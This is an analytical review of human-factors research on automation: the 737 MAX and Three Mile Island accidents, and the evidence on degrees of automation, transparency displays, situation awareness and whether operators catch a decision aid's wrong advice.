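Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to rise too steeply. To keep the handling familiar, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It did this while the pilots were flying by hand, without notifying them.

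Skraaning and colleagues recount that Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Designers had considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure but later merged it with another system's failure indicator. According to the minutes of one meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Sparing the pilots' attention was therefore not Boeing's only reason for hiding MCAS.

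The original software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, the software started again five seconds after they released the switch. If a pilot reversed two degrees each time, the stabiliser would end each round half a degree further towards nose-down, and after five rounds it would be 2.5 degrees from where it began.

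On 29 October 2018, the left-hand sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times and then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had intended the 737 MAX to warn crews when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this one lacked.

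A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. They knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did, so it was possible to survive the fault without an explanation of the system. But it would have been reckless to depend on crews finding the right switch without one.

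Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second accident. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The two accidents killed 346 people, a figure that Skraaning and colleagues misprint as 364.

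A later journal paper from the same institutions, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, describes the case as a catastrophic failure of automation transparency. That description fits the first accident, where a clear message that MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have pointed the crew to the switch. It fits the second less well, because that crew's most urgent problem was the force needed to turn the trim wheel.

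Boeing's redesign mainly limits when and how strongly the software can act. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also now train on it. These changes suggest that much of the danger came from letting a hidden program act repeatedly and forcefully on one unverified reading.

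People can catch a false input quickly if they have another source to compare it with. Michie and Johnston describe three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack that went out to American forces within eight months in 1979 and 1980. An operator caused the first by mistakenly loading an exercise tape, a failed chip caused the second, and the third apparently came from a deliberate attempt to reproduce the chip's failure. Staff cancelled each warning within minutes. In the first two cases, they could directly check the warning satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

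### A light that reported the command

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the display hid the failure. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened as it should when the pressure rose, but did not close when the pressure fell. A control room light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

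When a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically. The operators trusted a pressuriser level reading that boiling had made misleading, so they thought the cooling circuit was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

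A full view into the automation would not have exposed this fault. The control system had commanded the valve to close, so a display of its goals and actions would have shown the same thing as the light. To detect the fault, operators needed a measurement from outside the program, such as the valve's position or the flow through it. A display of the water balance might also have shown that water was leaving, if instruments had measured enough of the flows.

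Better training might have been enough without new equipment. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because they misread the water level. They closed the block valve after about twenty minutes, and since the reactor was at only 9 percent power, no serious harm followed. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

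The same control room also gave its operators far too much information. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Reading 100 alarms at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Meanwhile, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale.

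The alarms had lost much of their value before the accident began. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit in the control room, and operators could not identify a new problem from an alarm that was also lit on ordinary days. The plant's architects had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous but had not resolved the problem, and an operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978. Michie and Johnston also quote James Higgins, a reactor inspector who was in the room and, despite his expertise, did not pick up an indication that hydrogen had exploded.

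The operators thus lacked one important fact, the valve's true position, while more than a hundred alarms drew their attention. Showing that position would have added one item to the display, and ranking the alarms would have removed dozens. The control room needed both changes, so asking only whether operators should see more or less information overlooks part of the problem.

### Operators who stand back

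Automation can also fail without any part of it breaking. In 1975 the Dutch steelmaker Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated mill at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, to roll hot steel into strip. The managers expected output to rise, but it fell. They called in consultants from the British Steel Corporation. Michie and Johnston report the consultants' findings from a summary in *New Scientist*.

The operators did not fully understand the theory behind the computer's control programs. They became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control stations unmanned. At other times they intervened late, only when something was very clearly going wrong, and productivity dropped below that of mills with traditional controls. The designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the material they were rolling.

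The consultants recommended keeping operators in closer touch with the process, using displays that helped them understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the mill. Of all these cases, this one gives the best reason to show operators how the machine reaches its decisions, because they hesitated partly out of uncertainty about what the program was doing. But a clearer view of the steel might have helped as much, and the published account includes no trial of either change. It also gives no figures for the fall in output, and a new mill can lose production for many other reasons.

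Bainbridge, like Michie and Johnston, thought that making a computer's decisions easy to follow could reduce efficiency. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the aid added to their work. At IJmuiden, explanations would probably have justified the lost efficiency only if they had made the operators confident enough to act sooner.

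### The trade-off in eighteen experiments

Accident reports can't show how often a design worked without trouble, so they are poor evidence of how automation affects people in general. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine had a higher degree of automation if it took over later stages or did more within a stage. In the control room, an aid that highlights the falling level works at the first stage, and one that diagnoses a leak works at the second. An aid that recommends closing the valve works at the third stage, and one that closes it automatically works at the fourth.

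Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which in the absence of ties is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means that every increase lowered it.

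| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked but did harm after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls. The reduction in workload was the least certain of the four results.

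The harm was worst when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. Six experiments compared conditions on either side of that line, but only two measured performance after a failure, and both came from a Berlin research group to which Onnasch and a co-author belonged. In those two, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it. This would support the case for aids that inform without recommending, which in the leak example would diagnose the leak but not advise closing the valve.

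Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which recovery took a second longer could score −1, the same as one in which operators lost control altogether. The figure for awareness needs particular caution because Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it was lower with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it was higher.

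All of this concerns how much the machine did, not how much it showed. Onnasch and colleagues looked for signs that clearer displays of the automation had reduced the harm. They found none, but thought they had too few experiments to rule out an effect.

### Trained operators in realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to real control rooms. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They compare those four with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full plant simulator, with four degrees of automation for their procedures. More automation did not significantly change the operators' performance or workload, but their situation awareness rose considerably.

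More automation improved routine performance, its usual benefit, in only one of these five experiments. Performance worsened in another and did not change significantly in the other three. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for predicting how the degree of automation will affect performance, awareness or workload in complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to the engineer David Kaber, who had helped write up several of the 18 experiments. Kaber accepted that results on levels of automation conflicted, but wanted to refine the idea with more detailed models, partly because designers find it useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts badly can't be very useful, and that researchers had already had 65 years to improve it. They cited airlines that had stopped ranking cockpit automation by level because pilots switch its functions on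 and off in many combinations. On China Airlines flight 006, the captain released the autopilot from holding altitude as the aircraft slowed, but it kept steering, so no single level would have described what it was doing.

The criticism of student experiments is reasonable, especially for the nuclear industry, whose operators train for years. But the nuclear experiment gave no result for performance after a failure, which is half of the trade-off. Only one of the five realistic experiments gave such a result, and in that one the degree of automation made no significant difference to how well air traffic controllers managed without the aid.

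Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off (DOA stands for degree of automation). Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that automation need not dull experienced operators' awareness while it is working, but the critics seem to be right about what the experiment left out. Testing whether the same operators could cope without automation would require letting crews get used to several degrees of it and then making it fail without warning.

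## Whether seeing into the machine improves awareness, and at what cost

Designers show operators what an automatic system is doing so that operators stay aware enough to catch its failures and take over. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues had too few experiments to tell whether such displays work. Researchers have run many more since, and the results conflict.

Part of the difficulty is that an experimenter can ask operators about the process, such as whether the pressuriser level is falling, or about the machine, such as which leak the aid has identified as possible. A display of the machine's reasoning contains many of the answers to questions about the machine, so it should make those questions easier. A good result would therefore be that operators learn more about the machine without losing track of the process, and then do the job better.

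### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The most realistic tests used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three such experiments with licensed operating crews.

In the first two experiments, the new displays showed small automatic functions that work on individual pieces of equipment. These included interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold; controllers, which keep a quantity at a set value; limitations and protections, which keep equipment within safe bounds; and programs, which take a component through a fixed sequence. In the third, the automation carried out the plant's operating procedures itself, and separate displays showed the crew what this "agent" was doing.

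The crews performed better with the transparent displays in the first two experiments but not in the third. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the harm done by hidden automation at the component level, but that designers should be careful about extending the principle to agents.

The difference makes sense given what an operator learns from each kind of display. Suppose an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens. A mark beside the pump shows that an interlock is holding it because the upstream valve is closed. The operator learns about both the automation and the plant without looking away from the pump. If a window shows that an agent has reached step 14 of a procedure, the operator learns about the agent but still has to look elsewhere to find out what step 14 did to the plant.

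This is only one possible explanation. The third experiment changed the kind of automation, how much work it did and where the crew saw it, so nobody can tell which change removed the benefit. The positive results are still fairly persuasive, because Skraaning and Jamieson have been among the sharpest critics of other research on transparency.

### Navigators and a self-steering ship

Maritime experiments have given a more favourable result for an agent. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

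The navigators' awareness improved as the display showed more, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally made awareness worse, increased workload and slowed the navigators down, except that the fuller displays cancelled out its effect on comprehension, Endsley's second level of awareness.

This result is weaker than it first appears because comprehension in the navigators' task meant understanding the agent's reasoning, which some of the displays presented directly. Navigators who could read the system's reasons were likely to understand them better than navigators who had to guess. The experiment shows that the displays were readable and that reading them did not feel like hard work, but not that the navigators knew more about the sea around them or would have taken over sooner when the system made a mistake.

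Navigators also took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the displays showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn against applying the principle to urgent work. How much the delay matters depends on the process. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close by about 150 metres in ten seconds, roughly one percent of the distance if they start eight nautical miles apart. In the earlier example of two airliners, the pilot lost half of the climb by reading for ten seconds.

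### What a review of 17 experiments found

The earlier paper *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gathered 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical work and sorted them by whether the person responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents, or only monitored.

The overall trend favoured transparency. For people who responded to proposals or supervised agents, transparency seemed to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload. This conclusion did not cover people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into existing displays.

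The gap for monitoring matters because operators of automated plants spend much of their time monitoring. An operator who must accept or reject a proposal has a reason to read the explanation then, but one who is only watching has no particular time to read it and may stop looking after a few uneventful hours.

### Army aviators and the workload panel

A recent study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory appears to contradict this trend. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 rated Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They conclude that transparent displays increased workload and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays as the default in Army aircraft.

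The aviators worked on four simultaneous tasks in a desktop program rather than flying a simulated helicopter. They had to press a matching button within five seconds when one of four lights came on, keep a drifting circle over a target with a joystick, retune a radio when they heard their own callsign, and keep two fuel tanks near a target level by switching pumps.

An automatic system could take over any of these tasks. Vogl and colleagues fixed its performance at about 80 percent, or 85 percent for the joystick task, to resemble a novice or someone slightly better. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system moved to take a task away, and when it fell below a lower one, the system moved to give one back.

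With the opaque display, the aviators' only view of this system was a row of switches in the lower left corner of the screen. The transparent display kept the switches and added a panel on the right that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching tasks. The panel also let aviators adjust, within limits, how the system made its decisions.

Vogl and colleagues also varied who made the final decision. In "voluntary" runs, a switch turned red to suggest handing over a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator chose whether to do so. In "forced" runs, the system moved tasks back and forth by itself. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The researchers measured awareness with a freeze-probe test, scored from 0 to 1, and the aviators rated their workload afterwards on the NASA-TLX scale, which runs to 100.

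| Display and handover | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 61.1 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 61.8 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 62.2 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 59.9 |

These averages support the conclusion about comprehension but contradict the one about projection, which was much higher with the transparent display. The error probably came from the way Vogl and colleagues combined their ten measures of awareness. They calculated a weighted score that best separated the two displays, and the opaque display scored higher. Projection had a negative weight, so a high score went with poor projection, but they interpreted it as good projection.

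The conclusion about workload has a similar problem, because only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly between the displays. These were the score for responding to lights and a measure of how efficiently the aviators multitasked. Both were better with the transparent display, if the published averages follow the scoring rule printed beneath them. Aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays, whether they did so after each run (p = 0.77) or every 30 seconds during it (p = 0.56). Pupil size and heart rhythm did not differ significantly either.

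The effect sizes that Vogl and colleagues give, η² = 0.35 for workload and 0.29 for awareness, belong to combined scores of this kind and not to any single measure. An η² is the share of the variation in scores that goes with a change in conditions. When each person serves in every condition, the calculation leaves out stable differences between people, and it can be found from the test statistic:

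η² = F / (F + 23)

where 23 is the number of aviators minus one. For workload, F was 12.52, which gives 0.35. This figure reflects how consistently people changed, and a consistent change can be tiny. For example, one measure of how widely the aviators' eyes moved around the screen had an η² of 0.55, although its average was 0.86 under both opaque conditions and 0.86 and 0.87 under the transparent ones.

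The apparent gain in projection is also unreliable. In the opaque, forced condition, the mean score was 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Five aviators scoring 1 and nineteen scoring 0 would produce exactly those figures, so that score may come from a single all-or-nothing question. The standard deviation was much smaller in the other three conditions, which suggests that the questions were not equally difficult. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with understanding the tasks or the automation.

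One comprehension question asked which tasks the system had automated in the previous round. When aviators made the switch themselves, they scored 0.85 with the opaque display and 0.82 with the transparent one. When the system switched tasks without asking, they scored 0.70 and 0.57, respectively. Making the switch themselves therefore helped aviators more than either display did, probably because people remember what they have just decided. This fits Onnasch and colleagues' suggestion that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it.

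The panel may have reduced comprehension in the forced runs by drawing attention away from what the system had done. It showed the aviator's estimated workload, which explained why the system might act soon, but it did not show which tasks the system had taken. An aviator watching the estimate approach its threshold could easily have missed the switch that changed on the other side of the screen.

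So the study does not show that transparency raises workload, and its evidence on awareness is mixed. It also concerns automation that takes over simple tasks for a few minutes at a time. A decision aid that diagnoses a leak leaves the work with the operator, who has much more reason to want to know how the aid reached its diagnosis.

### The evidence for the agent transparency model

Designers have used Chen's three-level model for many displays of an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts, but the experiments supporting it are less informative than one would expect from their number. Skraaning and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the results in the main publications up to 2020, all of which concerned military decision aids.

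Performance sometimes improved as displays added levels, but not always in the predicted order. Trust rose clearly in one experiment but only in certain blocks of trials in another. Most differences in workload were weak and not statistically significant.

The results were thinnest on situation awareness, the outcome the model is named after. Three of the publications contained no results on it. One experiment found several of the predicted improvements but not others, and another found no effect. Skraaning and colleagues call the improvements small but report effect sizes of η² = 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large. The decimal point is probably misplaced, but even 0.06 is conventionally a medium effect, so "small" may slightly understate the improvements.

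They also point out that the experiments would have tested the model better with a baseline condition. Comparing a display of an agent's goals with one that adds its reasons can show whether the reasons help, but not whether operators would have done just as well with neither the goals nor the reasons.

Chen's model predicts benefits, so a failure to reduce workload counts against it. But the weak results on workload are somewhat reassuring for a designer who is worried about overload. If operators can see much more of what an agent is doing and report about the same effort, the display has at least not added much to their workload. The navigators at sea showed the same pattern. However, small experiments often miss real increases in workload, and people's ratings of their own effort don't measure what they failed to notice while reading.

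### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Two attempts in 2023 to combine the results of experiments came to different conclusions. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise the more favourable one, by Sargent and colleagues. It found that adding transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed, and that it increased their situation awareness. The analysis covered both normal operation and failures of the automation.

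Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, where one analysis of ten studies did not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance on average. This was part of a wider project at the University of Toronto, which she began because she thought existing reviews described the literature without measuring how large and consistent the effects were.

The two results are not strictly contradictory, because failing to establish an average benefit is different from establishing that there is none. Rajabiyazdi's conclusion concerned all studies comparable to the ten, not just the ten themselves. An analysis that generalises in this way has to allow for real differences between studies as well as chance. If all the studies are about the same size, the standard error of the average effect is

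SE = √[(τ² + v) / k]

Here k is the number of studies, v is the chance variation in each result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.6 and v is 0.09, with effects measured in standard deviations of performance. Ten studies then give a standard error of 0.21 and a 95 percent confidence interval that extends about 0.48 either side of the average, so a worthwhile average benefit of 0.45 could not be distinguished from zero. With forty such studies, the interval would extend about 0.21 either side, and the same benefit could be distinguished from zero.

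The analyses also differed in what they combined. Sargent and colleagues defined transparency broadly to include showing the raw data behind a piece of advice, showing the aid's confidence in that advice and teaching people how its algorithm works. Teaching happens before the task and takes up no room on the screen, and raw data may help an operator even if the aid is switched off. Because the interventions are so different, a designer can't tell from a positive average across all three which one to use.

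*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a later experiment in which people managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser. More information about the adviser's reasons improved every outcome, but also showing its confidence did not improve how accurately people used the adviser.

How performance is measured could also matter. Rajabiyazdi combined measures of task performance, while Sargent and colleagues summarize accuracy and speed separately. If people with a fuller display make better decisions but take longer to reach them, a combined analysis may find little change. Sargent and colleagues found gains in both on average, but the navigators were slower when they could see the system's reasoning, so accuracy and speed don't always improve together.

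Sargent and colleagues' finding on accuracy is therefore good evidence that some kinds of transparency help in some tasks, but it isn't a reliable basis for predicting whether a new display will help. They also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

### Whether awareness predicts performance

Better awareness matters to a plant's owners mainly if it leads to better work. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, examined the link between awareness and performance using 678 results from 77 papers, which used ten different measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that performance rises exactly in step with awareness.

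A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about seven percent of the variation in performance. If awareness and performance are both normally distributed, someone with above-average awareness has a 58 percent chance of above-average performance. Bakdash and colleagues also estimated that individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The chance would be 70 percent at the top of that range and 45 percent at the bottom, where an operator with above-average awareness would be slightly more likely to perform below average than above it.

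Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not improve performance by any useful amount, and that researchers may need to revise the major theories of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* combines 265 results, some of them newer, and sounds more encouraging because it calls the association between awareness and performance moderate. But Bakdash and colleagues also describe the averages for their ten measures as medium at most, so part of the contrast is a difference in wording.

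Endsley has defended a stronger link. Her review of 243 studies found that SAGAT, the main freeze-probe test, predicted performance as well as SPAM, in which operators answer while they work. Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that she had selected results by statistical significance, which inflates the average.

This bias can be large when studies are small. With 25 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.26, roughly one study in four would reach that threshold by luck. A reviewer who averaged only those studies would get at least 0.40, more than 50% above the true value. The objection therefore seems sound, and the lower estimate of 0.26 is probably closer to the typical result.

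But a low average correlation between awareness and performance is partly to be expected under Endsley's theory, in which awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator can understand a leak and still turn the wrong valve, or misjudge it and have an interlock prevent the harm. While automation is running smoothly, the operator's awareness may not affect the results. It matters when the operator has to step in, which never happens in many experiments.

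Most tests also give each question equal weight, so their scores don't distinguish important knowledge from trivial knowledge. At Three Mile Island, an operator could have answered questions about dozens of quantities correctly, earned an excellent score, and still performed disastrously because they didn't know the relief valve was open. Designers might learn more from a few questions about facts that would change the operator's next action than from an overall score.

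A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance. With a curve, the same gain in awareness goes with a different change in performance depending on how aware the team already is, so a single correlation describes the relationship poorly at both low and high awareness.

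The weak average link between awareness and performance helps explain why research on transparency looks so inconsistent. Suppose a display raises awareness by half a standard deviation, which would be a good result, and that awareness affects performance as strongly as the correlation of 0.26 suggests. Performance would rise by 0.5 × 0.26, or 0.13 standard deviations. A comparison of two separate groups would need more than 900 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that. No study of licensed operators could recruit nearly that many, so even when a display works, studies should usually find better awareness without a detectable gain in performance. To justify such a display, its designers need either a direct effect on performance or a rare event in which one extra fact makes a large difference.

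### Content, time and other tasks

The content of a display seems to matter more than the amount it shows. The nuclear crews benefited from displays of interlocks and controllers, which also showed why the equipment was behaving as it was. The navigators' fuller displays showed the ships and the planned manoeuvre. The aviators' panel showed an estimate of their own workload, which gave them no information about the lights, the radio or the fuel. In the control room, a mark on the pressuriser's level gauge could show that the aid relies on that gauge alone, and would probably be more useful than a separate window listing the aid's current activity.

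Differences in the tasks can explain the conflicting results on time. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared high with medium transparency in an experiment with 193 participants. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with high transparency and 18.0 with medium (η² = 0.15). Rated workload was also slightly lower, at 53.0 compared with 57.6 (η² = 0.02). The navigators had been asked to interpret the system, so more information slowed them by giving them more to read. People who have to check advice need the facts behind it anyway, and a display that shows those facts can save them from having to search.

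That saving depends on having time to look. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, correct decisions were also faster and workload was lower with more transparency, but the participants were novices with few other tasks. Someone flying an aircraft or handling several alarms has to look away from something else to check a panel. The aviators' scores showed no clear sign of this lost viewing time, even with four tasks at once, but their tasks were simple and each run lasted only ten minutes.

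Most of these experiments may also measure the effort transparency demands more fully than its benefit. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (2025) presents transparency as a remedy for the sudden rise in workload when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand what the automation is doing. A permanent display takes operators' attention throughout the shift, but they may need it for only a few minutes a year. An experiment without any surprises will measure the effort of reading the display but not how much it helps when something unexpected happens. However, an operator who has ignored a panel for months may not be able to use it when that happens.

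### Information on demand

One way to reduce the drawbacks of showing the machine's reasons is to hide them until the operator asks. Vogl and colleagues recommend this mainly for training, rehearsal and quieter phases of flight, although their experiment did not test it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports two experiments in which people could choose how much information to see about an automated adviser.

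Letting people ask for information did not help them use the adviser more accurately than a fixed display did, whether the fixed display showed little or much. The researchers had expected it to help, because people would pay closer attention to information they had asked for. In the first experiment, the amount of fixed information made no difference either, so choice had little to improve. In the second, a fuller fixed display helped people, but letting them choose still brought no reliable gain. Choosing did not add to their decision time or workload, and they trusted the adviser more than when they always had the sparser display.

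Choosing what to see therefore seems to take little effort, which may be reason enough to offer the choice where a permanent display would crowd the screen. But operators won't ask for information unless they suspect that something is missing, and a better layout can't change that. Before closing the sampling valve, the operator in the nuclear plant might reasonably open a list of the other leaks that the aid considered. But an operator with no reason to doubt the level gauge won't ask about it, so sensor failures still belong on the permanent display.

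## Whether operators can tell wrong advice from right

An operator who is responsible for a decision has to catch the aid's mistakes. However, someone can know the plant's state fairly well and still accept a bad recommendation. Researchers often report how accurately people use an aid as one average, which hides how often they accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

In an invented example, an aid recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. With display A, operators accept 76 of the good recommendations and reject 9 of the bad ones. With display B, they accept 68 and reject 17. Both displays lead to 85 correct decisions, but operators carry out 11 bad recommendations with display A and only 3 with display B. If carrying out a bad recommendation can damage a reactor and an unnecessary rejection causes an hour's delay, display B is much better.

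### Plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the most encouraging result. Participants supervised a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Participants also received intelligence messages, some of them relevant to the choice. One display showed only the basic plan. A fuller one added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the fullest also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

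*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for both outcomes. The figures for the basic plan are calculated from the increases it reports.

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons made operators more likely to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. The statements of uncertainty hardly affected how often operators accepted good advice, but they raised the rate at which operators rejected bad advice by 14 points, probably because they showed which part of the plan was most likely to be wrong.

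These percentages are based on few decisions per person. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reports that each participant completed eight missions with each display, and that plan B was better in 37 percent of missions. Each participant therefore saw about three bad recommendations per display, so a single decision changes a person's rejection rate by about 33 points.

The program was also wrong far more often than a useful aid should be. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved in the same way, those with the fullest display would have made the correct decision 88 percent of the time, slightly less than the 90 percent they would have achieved by accepting all its advice. The signal-detection account predicts this difficulty in filtering a good aid's advice.

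A later experiment with a similar task separated the program's uncertainty from its predictions. Barnes and his co-authors report that showing the uncertainty improved performance again, most clearly in rejecting bad advice. But the account that Bhaskara reviewed gave too few statistics to judge the gain.

More explanation does not always help. In another Army experiment, an agent suggested changes to a convoy's route. Giving a short reason, such as dense fog in the area, reduced people's over-reliance on the agent, but adding how long ago the fog report had arrived made performance worse. Barnes and colleagues call the extra detail superfluous, but operators ought to know how old a report is. Performance may have dropped because participants couldn't tell what an hour-old report implied about the road now.

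### The Western Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used a similar task in several experiments. On each mission, participants choose between two vehicles by comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would burn. The weight of each factor varies between missions. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as traffic or rain, which count only if they lie on a vehicle's route. When the aid recommends the wrong vehicle, it has left out one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

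Suppose arrival time matters most. Without traffic, the blue vehicle would take 20 minutes and the purple one 24, but traffic on the blue vehicle's route adds eight minutes, for a total of 28. The purple vehicle is the right choice, but an aid that leaves out the traffic will recommend the blue one. The fuller display shows a bar for each vehicle, with a symbol above it for every condition the aid included. An operator who compares the bars with the map can see that the traffic symbol is missing above the blue vehicle's bar.

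So the fuller display contained the evidence needed to catch the aid's mistakes. It still mainly helped people to accept good advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Good advice accepted, sparser and fuller display | Bad advice rejected, sparser and fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 25% | 86%, 91% | 72%, 73% |
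| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | 193 | Two levels | 88%, 94% | No significant difference |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first experiment | 73 | 20% | 88%, 92% | No significant difference |

In the experiment with 131 students, the fuller display added about four correct decisions per hundred missions, nearly all from accepting good advice. But d′, the usual measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. This measure combines how well people accept good advice and reject bad advice, so it can rise even when they catch no more errors. A buyer who read only that people used the aid "more accurately" could easily conclude that they had become better at catching its mistakes.

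*Adaptable Automation Transparency* also pools six of the group's experiments. Overall, the fuller displays led people to accept more good advice but not to reject more bad advice, and people became more inclined to agree with the aid.

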